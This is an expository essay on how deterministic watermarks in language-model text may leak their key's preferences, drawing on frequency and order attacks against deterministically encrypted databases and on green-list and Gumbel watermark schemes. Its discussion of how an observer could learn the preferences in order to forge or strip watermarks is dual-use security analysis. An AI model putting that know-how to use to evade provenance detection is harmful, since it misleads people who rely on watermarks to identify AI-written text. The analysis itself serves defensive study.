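# Key leakage from deterministic watermarks in language model text

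## Secret keys and watermarks in model-written text

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a language model's word choices. The company that runs the model uses a secret key to create the pattern, and anyone with the same key can later test a passage and say, with some confidence, whether the model wrote it. Readers don't notice the pattern because it consists only of ordinary words. The name comes from papermaking. *SoK* (Zhao, Gunn and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, traces it to the thirteenth century, when papermakers began to set wire patterns in their moulds to identify the mill. In *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking*, the computer scientist Aaronson says he proposed a watermark for language models at OpenAI in 2022, the first as far as he knows.

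The key never appears in the text. But many of these watermarks are deterministic, meaning that a given key always makes the same next words more likely after the same few preceding words. Someone who collects many outputs may therefore start to see which words the key makes more likely, and where. Cryptographers have long known of a similar weakness in encryption that always turns the same message into the same ciphertext, so that an eavesdropper can compile a dictionary of the two. How far watermarks share this weakness has become a practical question, since Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all mark text now.

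### How a language model chooses its next token

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words that the model represents as numbers. In *How Claude's Text Watermarking Works*, Raschka (2026) shows the phrase "The capital of Germany is" becoming 785, 6722, 315, 9856 and 374. From the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and this set of probabilities is called the next-token distribution. The software then draws one token at random, so that a token with probability 0.4 comes up four times in ten, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next position. This random draw is called sampling, and it is why a chatbot can give differently worded answers to the same question.

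The draw has a large effect on which word appears at some positions and almost none at others. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), the company's explanation of the watermark in its Claude models, gives an example of each. After "The weather today was cold and…", both "overcast" and "grey" are likely, and the choice hardly matters to the reader. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia…", the only right answer is "Mathematica".

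Entropy puts a number on the difference. For a next-token distribution with probabilities p, it is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens. The unit is the bit, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Suppose, for illustration, that the model gives "overcast" and "grey" 40% each, and "windy" and "damp" 10% each. The entropy at that position is about 1.7 bits. If the model gives "Mathematica" 99% and one other token the remaining 1%, the entropy is about 0.08 bits.

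A watermark needs entropy because it can only work where the model could have chosen differently. Anthropic therefore expects a sparser mark in factual passages and in code. When Claude only corrects the punctuation of someone else's text, there may be too few corrections for the watermark to be detected.

### Keys and pseudorandom functions

In ordinary sampling, a generator supplies a random number for each draw, and nobody keeps it. A watermark instead uses numbers that look just as random but that the operator can reproduce later. Anthropic compares this to a game of Monopoly in which the players read their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling a die. The game plays out as usual, but someone with a record of the moves could later work out where they probably came from. The analogy leaves out secrecy, since anyone can look up pi, while a watermark needs a sequence that only its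 owner can look up.

A pseudorandom function takes two inputs, a secret key and some piece of data, and returns a number. The same two inputs always give the same number, but the numbers look random to anyone without the key. Cryptographers require that an adversary who picks a great many inputs and sees the output for each still be essentially unable to tell the function from a table of truly random numbers. The key is a long random number. At 128 bits, a common length, there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys, far too many to try.

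Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca*, a December 2026 description of the French AI company's own watermark, explains the use of such a function with an example about coins. Someone uses a secret number to generate a stream of heads and tails that looks like fair tosses. That person can regenerate the stream, and so would notice if twelve tosses in a row in someone else's record matched it. A fair coin would produce the same twelve with probability 2⁻¹², or about 2.4 in 10,000.

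The adversary in the definition above gains nothing from querying the same input twice, because the table of coin tosses would also return the same entry twice. The guarantee therefore covers only how outputs look across different inputs. When an input repeats, so does its output, and an observer who recognises the input can reuse whatever the output revealed the first time without breaking the function. A designer can't simply remove this determinism, because the detector relies on it.

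A system should remain secure even when everything about it except the key is public. Cryptographers call this Kerckhoffs's principle, after Auguste Kerckhoffs, a nineteenth-century writer on military ciphers. *Know the Design, Pick the Attack* (Carmona, Irureta and colleagues, 2026) applies the principle to text watermarks. *Text Watermarking* (2026), a blog post for general readers, summarizes the technique as "Remember the seed", where the seed is the number that starts a pseudorandom sequence. The reasons for the principle are mostly practical. Companies publish their designs and staff change jobs, while a key is small enough to guard closely and to replace if it leaks.

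### Marking a text and testing for the mark

A keyed watermark feeds the secret key and the context (the tokens just before the position to fill) into a pseudorandom function. The output determines which candidate tokens are favoured at that position. Some schemes then make the favoured tokens a little more likely and sample as usual. Others leave the probabilities unchanged and use the function's output instead of a random number to draw the token. Carmona and colleagues note that the key holder runs the same test in both cases, checking whether favoured tokens appear more often than they would by chance.

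樊 (2026), in the Chinese newspaper article *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, reports a simplified example from Li Xiang, the first author of OpenAI's technical report on its watermark. A model completing "The weather today is very…" gives "warm" and "cold" an even chance. Half of all possible keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. Averaged over all keys, each word still has a 50% chance. But if the company uses a single key, the odds are 70 to 30 in favour of one of the words, and they are the same whenever that context recurs. In a different context, the preference may reverse. Anthropic likewise says that its own watermark does not make Claude favour "overcast" everywhere, because the choice depends on the preceding words.

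The simplest detector counts how many tokens in a passage are on the green list, the part of the vocabulary that the key favours in a given context. The list's share of the vocabulary is γ. At each position, the detector rebuilds the list from the key and the preceding tokens, then checks whether the token there is on it. It needs neither the prompt nor the model. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, describe the same kind of reconstruction for OpenAI's scheme, where the detector uses the key and a hash function (a fixed recipe for scrambling data) to recover the pseudorandom values that the model used while writing.

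A person writing without the key lands on the green list by luck, about γ of the time. In T tokens that makes γT hits on average, with a standard deviation of √(Tγ(1 − γ)), the usual formula for a run of independent trials. The detector takes the actual number of hits, g, and expresses the surplus in standard deviations:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

In a 200-token passage with γ = 0.5, the expected number of green tokens by chance is 100, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.07. If 130 tokens are green, z = 30 / 7.07, or about 4.2. Among a million passages by people without the key, between ten and twenty would score that high by chance. An operator who accepts a 1% false alarm rate could lower the threshold to about 2.3.

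Much of the appeal of watermarks is that this error rate can be calculated beforehand. Programs that look for a machine-like style have no key to test against, and Zhao and colleagues write that these programs' reported error rates are typically above one in a thousand and come from limited datasets. But the watermark calculation assumes that every token is an independent trial. Repeated text violates this assumption because the same phrase produces the same contexts and the same hits, which a naive detector counts as new evidence.

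A given share of green tokens is also stronger evidence in a longer text. At 65% green, as in the example, z is 0.3 × √T, which is about 2.1 for 50 tokens, 4.2 for 200 and 8.5 for 800. Low entropy makes detection harder because the key has no influence where the model has no real choice of token, so the green share drifts back to γ. OpenAI's detector sums a different score instead of counting green tokens, but its results follow the same pattern. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports the company's figures. At a target of 1% false positives, the detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token ones. For mathematics and other material with less freedom in wording, OpenAI said only that the rates were "substantially lower".

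### The observer

Leakage concerns an outside observer who can read a great many of the marked model's outputs and may also choose the prompts, as any chatbot customer can. The observer also knows how the watermark works, as Kerckhoffs's principle assumes, but has neither the key nor the detector.

Carmona and colleagues assume an attacker in nearly this position who also has ordinary text from the same domain and a language model of the attacker's own. Neither is hard to obtain. The ordinary text helps with the observer's main difficulty, which is telling whether the key favoured a word such as "overcast" or the word was simply likely. One output is not enough to tell, but comparing many outputs with unmarked text starts to become informative if the same contexts keep recurring. An observer who only reads what others have published cannot choose the contexts, so being able to choose prompts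 is potentially a large advantage.

The lack of a detector also limits the observer, who can guess what the key favours but cannot submit a passage to check the guess.

People might want to learn a watermark's preferences out of curiosity or to study its security, but the main worry is forgery, in which someone without the key writes text that the detector accepts. Carmona and colleagues consider forgery more damaging than erasing a watermark because it creates false evidence against a provider or a person.

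### Watermarks in use, and what the companies keep back

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to ensure that their outputs are "marked in a machine-readable format", as quoted by Zhao and colleagues. Recital 133, an explanatory passage of the Act, mentions watermarks and cryptographic methods as possible ways to do this. *EU AI Act and copyright*, the Apache open-source foundation's guide for contributors to its projects, lists text among the outputs covered and gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the EU's AI Office gains enforcement powers. Companies had until 2 December to bring older models into line, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection*. A provider could in principle keep a record of everything its models write and look passages up in it. Zhao and colleagues object that such a record would need a lot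 of storage and coordination between companies, could expose private conversations, and could not cover open-source models.

Google was marking text well before the duty applied. Axios' *Google devises new watermark for AI-made text* (2024) reported that Google announced the feature, part of its SynthID family of watermarks, on 14 May 2024. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, describes it as covering text from the Gemini app and website. Google's *SynthID Detector* puts the number of marked items at over 10 billion, a figure that also includes images, audio and video. Google has been the most open of the three companies about its method. The Decoder reported that it released the code for the text version as open source and published a detailed description in the journal *Nature*. However, Google offers the public no tool for checking text from the Gemini models it hosts, and the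 open-source detector works only for people who run a model themselves.

Anthropic announced its watermark on 14 August 2026. It says the mark is a version of Google's published method, that the key and "a few words that come before" determine the choice of word, and that nothing in the mark or the key can identify a user. Anthropic's help page, *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, adds that the mark applies worldwide and in every Claude product. The list of supported models now goes back to Claude Opus 3, but Anthropic warns that some older models may not carry the mark reliably when a customer changes the sampling settings. Anthropic has not released the exact version it runs, and it says more detailed technical guidance is still to come. The detector is in private preview, open to regulators, news media, fact-checkers, independent researchers and similar groups, and to some companies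 that need it for their own compliance.

OpenAI followed on 5 October 2026, with more reservations. Its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. Eligible users of ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, get watermarked text by default only in the EU, while API customers anywhere can turn the watermark on. OpenAI published a technical report on the method, which it calls textGrain, and said it planned an open-source release. The report was detailed enough for Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee to derive mathematical limits on detection within the same month. Rijo notes that OpenAI's documents named neither the models involved nor the criteria for eligibility. Only approved researchers and expert organisations can use the detector, which reports only whether it found a watermark.

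The assumption that an observer knows the watermark's design is nearly true for Google. For Anthropic and OpenAI it is a cautious assumption, since Carmona and colleagues point out that the versions these companies deploy are not public. None of the three shares its key. Restricting access to detectors adds protection that Kerckhoffs's principle does not require, but Stellman (2026), in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, observes that it leaves most people unable to test for Claude's mark. This protection will probably weaken first, because Anthropic already plans to widen access over time and anyone with access to a detector can use it to check a guess.

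## Deterministic encryption and what repeated ciphertexts reveal

An eavesdropper on encrypted messages, like an observer of a watermarked model, knows the method but not the key. Cryptographers have studied eavesdroppers for much longer than researchers have studied watermark observers. They have a precise test for whether repeated outputs leak information, and they have measured this leakage on real medical records.

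Encryption uses a key to turn a readable message, the plaintext, into a scrambled one, the ciphertext. In deterministic encryption, a given plaintext and key always produce the same ciphertext. Probabilistic encryption adds fresh random numbers each time, so one plaintext has a huge number of possible ciphertexts, and the recipient can decrypt any of them.

Rosulek (2021), in *Security Against Chosen Plaintext Attacks*, a textbook chapter, shows how to build probabilistic encryption from a pseudorandom function F. For each message m, the sender picks a random number r and sends the pair

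(r, F(k, r) ⊕ m)

where k is the key and ⊕ means flipping a bit of m wherever F(k, r) has a 1. The recipient recomputes F(k, r) and flips the same bits back. The eavesdropper sees r but can't compute F(k, r) without the key. If the sender repeats m, a new r makes the second ciphertext look unrelated to the first.

This only works while r doesn't repeat, because two messages with the same r have the same bits flipped. Heninger (2026), in *CSE 107*, a cryptography course at UC San Diego, gives the example of WEP, an early Wi-Fi security standard. Its r was only 24 bits long, so there was a 50% chance of a repeat after about 5,000 packets. Some designs avoid chance repeats by using a nonce, a number that the sender never uses twice.

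Deterministic encryption can also reveal repetition within a single message. Many ciphers work on blocks of a fixed length, and the obvious way to encrypt a longer message is to encrypt each block separately with the same key. Identical blocks then produce identical ciphertext. If someone encrypts a picture this way, its outlines often remain visible because areas of uniform colour become areas of uniform pattern.

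### The chosen-plaintext game

Goldwasser and Micali (1982), in *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker*, proposed that someone who knows the encryption method and sees the ciphertext should learn nothing about the plaintext. Even if nobody can recover the whole message, a scheme fails this standard if it reveals a single fact about it, such as whether it matches yesterday's message.

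Cryptographers test for this with a game between a challenger, who holds the key, and an observer, who doesn't. The observer can ask the challenger to encrypt any messages at any point in the game. For the challenge itself, the observer names two messages of equal length, m₀ and m₁. The challenger tosses a coin to choose one, encrypts it and hands over the ciphertext, and the observer guesses which message it contains. The observer's advantage is

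advantage = 2 × Pr[correct guess] − 1

which is 0 for someone who guesses blindly and 1 for someone who is always right. A scheme is secure against chosen-plaintext attack if no observer with realistic computing power has more than a negligible advantage.

In practice, an observer can influence which messages are encrypted. In a historical example from Heninger, the British military laid mines in particular places, hoping the Germans would send encrypted messages about them.

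Against a deterministic scheme, the observer wins in three steps:

1. Ask the challenger to encrypt m₀ and m₁, and keep the results, c₀ and c₁.
2. Submit m₀ and m₁ as the two candidates, and receive the challenge ciphertext c.
3. Compare. If c equals c₀, answer m₀. If c equals c₁, answer m₁.

Exactly one of c₀ and c₁ will match c. The challenger's method always gives the same ciphertext for the same message, and two different messages can't share a ciphertext, or the recipient couldn't tell them apart. The observer is therefore right every time and has an advantage of 1. A stronger cipher or a longer key makes no difference, since the observer never tries to break the cipher or find the key. The comparison is useless against a probabilistic scheme, because c will almost certainly differ from both c₀ and c₁ whichever message it contains.

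Rosulek compares encryption to sealing text in envelopes, where nobody should be able to tell that two envelopes contain the same text. If an observer can tell, the harm depends on what the messages are and what else the observer knows. The security game doesn't measure that harm.

### Equality, frequency and the dictionary

Suppose an embassy receives one encrypted word every evening, either "stay" or "leave". An eavesdropper sees the same ciphertext for thirty evenings and a different one on the thirty-first. The eavesdropper can't read either word but knows the instruction has changed. This is called equality leakage, and an eavesdropper can exploit it without any outside knowledge by comparing two ciphertexts.

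Frequency leakage is what an eavesdropper learns by counting how often each ciphertext occurs. An eavesdropper who also knows roughly how often each plaintext should occur can match the two. Over a year, the more common ciphertext presumably stands for "stay". *Inference Attacks on Property-Preserving Encrypted Databases* (Naveed, Kamara and Wright, 2015) traces the method to the philosopher and mathematician al-Kindi, who described it in the ninth century.

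A dictionary is a list of plaintexts whose ciphertexts the observer knows for certain. If the embassy staff leave on the thirty-first evening, the eavesdropper can fill in both entries and will immediately understand every later message. Other entries come from predictable phrases, such as the "Heil Hitler" that Heninger mentions at the end of German messages. The observer in the game builds a dictionary by requesting ciphertexts. Each entry reveals only its own plaintext, so the observer still can't read a word it has never matched to a ciphertext.

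Public-key encryption makes the dictionary even easier to compile, because anyone can use the encryption key. Bellare, Boldyreva and O'Neill point out in *Deterministic and Efficiently Searchable Encryption* (2007) that if a plaintext comes from a small known set, the observer can encrypt every candidate and see which result matches. When the key is secret, the observer has to get someone else to encrypt the candidates or count how often each ciphertext appears.

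### Reading a column without its key

A company has 1,000 customers and stores each one's sales region in an encrypted database column. The encryption is deterministic and uses a 128-bit key. A thief steals the database and finds only four different ciphertexts in the column. The company's annual report says that 45% of customers are in the North, 28% in the South, 17% in the East and 10% in the West. The thief counts how often each ciphertext appears and matches the most common one to the North, the next to the South, and so on, to infer each customer's region without the key.

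| Ciphertext (shortened) | Rows in the stolen column | Region of the same rank | Expected rows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9C41… | 461 | North | 450 |
| 07EB… | 271 | South | 280 |
| D35A… | 172 | East | 170 |
| 62F8… | 96 | West | 100 |

The thief can now read all 1,000 rows. The counts don't match the published shares exactly, but they only need to be in the same order. If the company's customers are like a random sample with those shares, the most likely mistake is swapping East and West, which has about a one in 100,000 chance of happening.

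The thief still doesn't know the key, but doesn't need it to learn which region each customer is in. The four plaintext-ciphertext pairs would let the thief recognise the right key, but only by trying keys one after another, which is infeasible at 128 bits. If the company adds a fifth region, the thief can't compute its ciphertext in advance, and columns encrypted under other keys are as safe as before.

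Counting works less well when two values are about equally common. If East had 15% of customers and West 14%, their counts would come out in the wrong order in about 28% of samples of 1,000 customers, and the thief would then misread about 290 rows. In samples of 100,000, the order would almost never be wrong. More data therefore helps the thief even if the encryption stays the same, provided the published shares are right.

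In its documentation for *Always Encrypted*, an encryption feature of the SQL Server database, Microsoft warns that deterministic encryption may let outsiders guess values from patterns in a column, especially if there are few possible values. One of its examples is a column that records a region as North, South, East or West.

### Hospital records

Naveed and colleagues studied how much of this would happen with real data in databases built like CryptDB, a research system that can search encrypted data without decrypting it. CryptDB wraps each entry in several layers of encryption, and the server removes layers until it can answer the application's queries. This leaves columns that users search for exact matches with deterministic encryption.

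The study simulated the theft of such a database. The records came from a national sample of US hospital stays in 2009, and the team attacked each of the 200 largest hospitals separately. Each had between about 13,000 and 122,000 patients. The simulated thief had one copy of the encrypted columns and never saw a query. The team took the expected frequencies from the 2004 edition of the same survey, which shared fewer than 4% of its hospitals with the 2009 sample. In a separate run, it used a public file of Texas hospital stays from 2008.

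Their main method paired ciphertexts with plaintexts to minimize the total squared difference in frequency. It decrypted exactly the same entries as pairing by rank. The team left open whether the two methods always agree. For squared differences they must, apart from ties, because swapping the plaintexts in any two pairs that are out of rank order lowers the total.

The table gives the results with the 2004 data. The row for race, for example, means that in 69.5% of the hospitals the method correctly recovered the race of at least 60% of patients.

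| Field | Possible values | Share of patients recovered, at least | Share of hospitals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Died in hospital | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| Mortality risk | 4 | 100% | 99% |
| Disease severity | 4 | 100% | 51% |
| Admission source | 5 | 90% | 38% |
| Primary payer | 6 | 90% | 37.5% |
| Race | 6 | 60% | 69.5% |
| Admission type | 6 | 60% | 65% |
| Major diagnostic category | 25 | 40% | 27.5% |
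| Age | 125 | 10% | 84.5% |
| Length of stay (days) | 365 | 83% | 50% |

Data with fewer distinct values is easier to recover, but the shape of the distribution matters at least as much. Mortality risk and disease severity both have four levels, yet the method recovered severity completely in only about half the hospitals, probably because some of its levels are close in frequency. Length of stay has 365 possible values but was still easy to attack, because most patients stay only a few days and a few correct matches cover most of the records. Ages are harder to recover because they are spread much more evenly, and many have nearly the same frequency.

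Results with the Texas file were similar, with slightly lower accuracy for race and diagnostic category. Naveed and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to regional differences in population. The thief can evidently use frequencies from different hospitals, a different year or even a different part of the country.

CryptDB also hides column names, but this didn't help much, because the number of distinct ciphertexts in a column narrows down what it contains. A column with about 125 is probably age. Sex and death in hospital both have two values, but they could be told apart in all 200 hospitals by how well their frequencies matched. Such columns are easy to read because, as the computer scientist Thomas Ristenpart explains in the National Academies' *Security Limitations of Encrypted Databases*, an account of a workshop talk, more women than men go to hospital, so the more common ciphertext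 stands for women and the other for men.

The designers of some of these systems objected that the study hadn't used them as intended, because administrators were supposed to mark sensitive fields for stronger encryption. Kamara replied in a 2015 Brown University blog post, *Attacking Encrypted Database Systems*, that nobody can then search those fields, so a searchable encrypted database would be useful only for data that hardly needs encrypting. The team had also checked a working medical records program, OpenEMR, and found that it used six of the twelve fields in the study, including sex, race and whether the patient died. Kamara's reply seems right for medical records, but the objection is stronger for a database whose sensitive fields nobody needs to search.

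### Microsoft's Always Encrypted

*LAMA* (2024), by Seah, Khu and colleagues, attacked a running product, whereas the hospital study worked from frequency counts. The team set up Microsoft's SQL Server 2019 and stored data on it using Always Encrypted, which encrypts entries on the customer's computer so that the people who run the server can't read them. Customers can choose deterministic or randomised encryption for each column. The team then took a single snapshot of what a dishonest administrator could see.

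They ran 15 experiments, each with a million encrypted rows and a million rows of similar unencrypted data to supply the expected frequencies. Most used hospital data from 2019, with the 2018 edition for comparison. Others used voter registers from Ohio and Florida. They tested each column twice, once with each type of encryption.

Under deterministic encryption, pairing by rank recovered over 95% of rows in 8 of the 15 columns, including sex, whether the patient died and whether the admission fell on a weekend. It did badly on names in the Ohio register, recovering 9% of rows for first names, of which there were 54,477, and 2% for last names, of which there were 143,012. Ristenpart says more generally that rare values are less likely to appear in the expected proportions, so an observer can be less confident about them.

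The quality of the comparison data also affected how much the method recovered. It recovered race in every row when it used the previous year's hospital records, and in 66% of rows when it used Florida's voter register.

Seah and colleagues report recovering over 95% of rows in 10 of the 15 randomised columns, although their table shows nine above that level and a tenth at 92%. Identical entries in these columns had different ciphertexts, so an attacker could not count repeats. The leak came from an index, not from the ciphertexts themselves. The server keeps this index so that it can quickly find all entries in a given range. To support these searches, the index must list the entries in the order of their plaintexts, and an administrator can read that order from the server's files.

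In the sales region example, order is enough to label nearly all the rows correctly. An index would list the company's 1,000 entries alphabetically, with all the East rows first, then North, South and West. Using the published shares, the thief labels the first 170 rows East, the next 450 North, the next 280 South and the last 100 West. The real counts are 172, 461, 271 and 96, so the thief mislabels the 19 rows between the assumed and true boundaries and gets 98.1% right without having seen two equal ciphertexts.

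The measured results are similar. In the nine best randomised columns, the team recovered 98% or 99% of rows. For age, which is hard to recover by counting, they recovered 74% from order alone, compared with 32% under deterministic encryption. Order and frequency together reveal even more. In the hospital study, Naveed and colleagues also tested a type of encryption that leaks both, and recovered at least 99% of ages in 82.5% of the large hospitals.

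Seah and colleagues told Microsoft about their findings before submitting the paper. They write that removing the index would protect the randomised columns again, but customers would lose range searches and the deterministic columns would be no safer. They prefer structured encryption, a family of methods in which the server learns how often a value occurs only when someone searches for it.

That reduces the leak but does not end it. In *Leakage-Abuse Attacks Against Structured Encryption for SQL*, Hoover, Ng and colleagues (2024), an overlapping team, used public data from Chicago to simulate an observer who watches searches as they happen. For many columns, once users had searched for a fifth of the distinct values, the observer could identify 10–20% of the values and over 40% of the rows the searches had returned. Columns with few values or very uneven frequencies were again the most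 exposed.

### When deterministic encryption is defensible

People still use deterministic encryption because equal ciphertexts let a server search encrypted data, even though they also help a thief. To find every customer called Alice, the user's software encrypts "Alice" and the server looks for that ciphertext. If the server keeps the ciphertexts sorted, the number of search steps is proportional to the logarithm of the number of records, or about 30 steps for a billion records. Bellare and colleagues contrast this with the more private public-key methods available when they wrote, which had to go through every record. According to Microsoft's documentation, customers can also group rows by a deterministic column and match it with columns in other tables.

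Deterministic encryption can also save storage space. If two people upload the same file to an encrypted service, the provider can keep a single copy only if it can see that the two ciphertexts are equal.

Bellare and colleagues asked how much privacy is possible if one insists on such features. Their answer depends on min-entropy, a stricter relative of the entropy that measures uncertainty about a model's next token. It considers only the most likely value:

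min-entropy = −log₂(probability of the most likely plaintext)

The sales regions have a min-entropy of about 1.15 bits, because the most likely value has a probability of 45%. A random 128-bit number has a min-entropy of 128 bits. When the min-entropy is high, the observer's best guess is almost certainly wrong, and encrypting candidates one by one to find a match is futile.

One of their constructions takes any secure probabilistic scheme for public-key encryption and replaces its random numbers with a hash of the public key and the message. The same message then always gives the same ciphertext, but an observer who can't guess the message can't reproduce the hash either. Bellare and colleagues prove a limit on the observer's advantage in learning anything about the messages, on the idealised assumption that the hash behaves like a truly random function:

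advantage ≤ δ + 2qv / 2^μ + ε

Here δ is the advantage an observer could have against the original probabilistic scheme, q is the number of hashes the observer computes, v is the number of encrypted messages, μ is their min-entropy in bits, and ε is a negligible term for the chance of guessing the public key. With a million messages of 128 bits of min-entropy each and 2⁶⁰ hashes, the middle term is about 2⁻⁴⁷, or less than one in a hundred trillion. For the sales regions, which have 1.15 bits of min-entropy, the middle term exceeds 1 after two hashes, so the theorem gives no security guarantee.

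Even for unpredictable messages, the guarantee doesn't hide which messages are equal, so a storage provider still sees that two customers have the same file. Bellare and colleagues also acknowledge that the fields people want to encrypt may not be unpredictable enough, and that in some cases the best possible privacy "may very well mean no privacy". For such fields they analyse a compromise that database researchers had already proposed, in which the server searches by a short tag that several plaintexts share. The shared tags partly hide how often each plaintext occurs, but the user has to filter out the false matches.

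The condition is different with a secret key, because the observer can't encrypt guesses. Bellare and colleagues describe a version of the chosen-plaintext game in which the challenger never encrypts the same message twice. This rules out the winning strategy above, and an ordinary block cipher is secure in this version of the game. A column of customer numbers from 1 to 1,000, each appearing once, satisfies the condition even though the numbers are entirely predictable. Each ciphertext also appears only once, so the observer can't use frequency to match ciphertexts to numbers.

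Encrypted values can be easy to recover even when they are evenly spread. In the dispute over the hospital study, one defence of the encrypted databases was that order-preserving encryption, in which ciphertexts sort in the same order as their plaintexts, was meant for "high-entropy values". Kamara answered with the example of ages from 0 to 124. Even if all 125 ages were equally likely, the maximum entropy possible, he estimated that every age would appear by the time a hospital had about 600 patients. A thief could then sort the ciphertexts and read off the ages in order. Of the 1,050 hospitals in the data, 827 exceeded that size. Deterministic encryption that doesn't preserve order would be safer here, because a thief couldn't rank equally common ages by frequency. But knowing a few patients' ages would still let the thief start a dictionary matching ciphertexts to ages.

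Russell and Wang had already built a definition around unpredictable messages in 2002, called entropic security. It requires that, when a message is highly uncertain to begin with, seeing the ciphertext doesn't noticeably help anyone work out any yes-or-no fact about it. The message has to be uncertain to the particular observer, so one that looks random to most people isn't protected from someone who has a short list of candidates. The safest thing to encrypt deterministically is therefore another secret key, since a random 128-bit key will practically never occur twice and nobody has a list of likely ones.

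## Which word choices repeat under one watermark key

Probabilistic encryption avoids repeats because the sender attaches a fresh random number to every ciphertext. Watermarked text is ordinary prose that people crop and paste into other documents, so it has no place to attach such a number. The detector may have only the key and a single paragraph, so it has to recompute the pseudorandom values from the words themselves. The same words therefore produce the same values each time they appear.

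The detector usually lacks the prompt too, so the values can't depend on it. In a reply to a blog reader, Aaronson calls this more or less the main technical problem that his 2022 scheme solved. The scheme favours certain short runs of tokens whatever the user asked, so the same preference appears in answers to unrelated prompts when the last few tokens match.

Text that the model has already written can replace the missing random number if it is unpredictable enough. *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues, 2023) describes a scheme by Christ and colleagues that hashes each block of text to seed the choices in the next block. The blocks vary in length so that each contains enough entropy to make a repeated seed very unlikely. However, changing any token in one block breaks the watermark in the next. Most schemes instead use a short window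 of preceding tokens, which makes the watermark more robust to edits, but the same short windows recur constantly.

With a window, the pseudorandom function has three inputs, which *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) lists as the candidate token v, the window w and the secret key K:

r = F(K, w, v)

The function returns a number r between 0 and 1, and it can be used for green lists, Aaronson's scheme and Google's. The implementation in that paper multiplies each input by its own large prime, adds the products and scrambles the sum. Changing one token in the window, or swapping two, gives an unrelated number. The implementation is much simpler than the functions cryptographers rely on.

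### Green lists

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, introduced the green list. At each position their software works as follows:

1. The model gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score, called a logit.
2. A hash of the preceding token seeds a random number generator.
3. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list, with a share γ of the tokens, and a red list with the rest.
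4. The software adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token.
5. It converts the logits into probabilities and samples a token as usual.

Adding δ to a logit multiplies the token's weight by e^δ before the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1 again. If the green tokens had a total probability of G to begin with, a token with probability p ends up with

green: p e^δ / (G e^δ + 1 − G)

red: p / (G e^δ + 1 − G)

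Suppose "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely, "overcast" is green, "grey" is red and δ is 2. The watermark makes "overcast" e², or about 7.4, times as likely as "grey", so "overcast" has an 88% chance and "grey" 12%. If both words are on the same list, they stay at 50% each. With γ = 0.5, that happens in about half of all contexts.

The boost has much less effect where the model is nearly certain. If "Mathematica" has a probability of 99% and is red, and the only alternative is green, the model still chooses "Mathematica" 93% of the time. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also describe a harsher version that bans red tokens outright, which they note could stop a model from writing "Obama" after "Barack".

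Green lists are not distortion-free. With γ = 0.5, the probability of "Mathematica" would average 97.7% across all keys instead of 99%, because it falls more when the word is red than it rises when the word is green. The shift toward green tokens is easy to measure over a whole passage. In a test with δ = 2 and half the vocabulary green, Kirchenbauer and colleagues generated about 500 passages of 200 tokens each from a small open model. On average, 159.5 tokens per passage were green, compared with the 100 expected by chance.

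Under one key, the same hashed tokens always produce the same green list. If the hash uses only the preceding token and "Obama" is green after "Barack", it is green after every "Barack", for every user, until the operator changes the key. Lists repeat less often when the hash uses more tokens. The Unigram watermark in *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text* (Zhao, Ananth and colleagues, 2024) uses no preceding tokens, so it has one fixed list and favours the same tokens everywhere. With a vocabulary of 50,000, hashing one preceding token gives 50,000 lists, hashing two gives 2.5 billion, and hashing four gives about 6 × 10¹⁸.

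An observer would see fewer combinations than those totals, because language uses only a small part of the possible combinations and repeats some of them constantly. Some designs also merge windows on purpose. One variant in *AutoMark* (2026), by Gloaguen and colleagues, hashes the preceding tokens as an unordered set, so "is cold" and "cold is" count as the same context.

*On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) calls the one-token version LeftHash and warns that outsiders could learn its lists by finding which words follow a given token less often than expected. For operators who want to keep the rule secret, it recommends SelfHash, which also includes the candidate token in the hash. Including that token widens the effective context by one token without looking further back. Each candidate must then be checked against a list it helps generate, so the software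 can't make one list and choose from it.

The recommended version of SelfHash has a width of four, but it picks the seed token by taking a minimum over the window. Two different windows can therefore lead to the same preference if the same token supplies the minimum in both. This is another reason the figure of 6 × 10¹⁸ combinations overstates the variety of its preferences.

### Gumbel sampling

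Aaronson's scheme leaves the model's probabilities alone and replaces the random draw. Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, a paper on a watermark from Meta, give the rule. The function assigns each candidate v a number r_v between 0 and 1, and the software picks the token with the largest value of

r_v^(1/p_v)

where p_v is the model's probability for that token. The scheme is usually called Gumbel sampling or Gumbel-max, after the Gumbel distribution, because the same rule can be written as adding random values from that distribution to the logarithms of the probabilities.

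Take three candidates with made-up numbers:

| Token | Probability p | Keyed value r | r^(1/p) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.01 |

The watermark selects B even though A is the more likely word, and it selects B every time the key, the window and the probabilities are the same.

Over random keys, each token still wins exactly as often as the model intended. If r is uniform between 0 and 1, the chance that r^(1/p) falls below some x is x^p. For token v to win at the value x, all its rivals must fall below x, which has probability x^(1 − p_v) because the rivals' probabilities add up to 1 − p_v. The chance that v wins is therefore

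∫₀¹ p_v x^(p_v − 1) · x^(1 − p_v) dx = p_v

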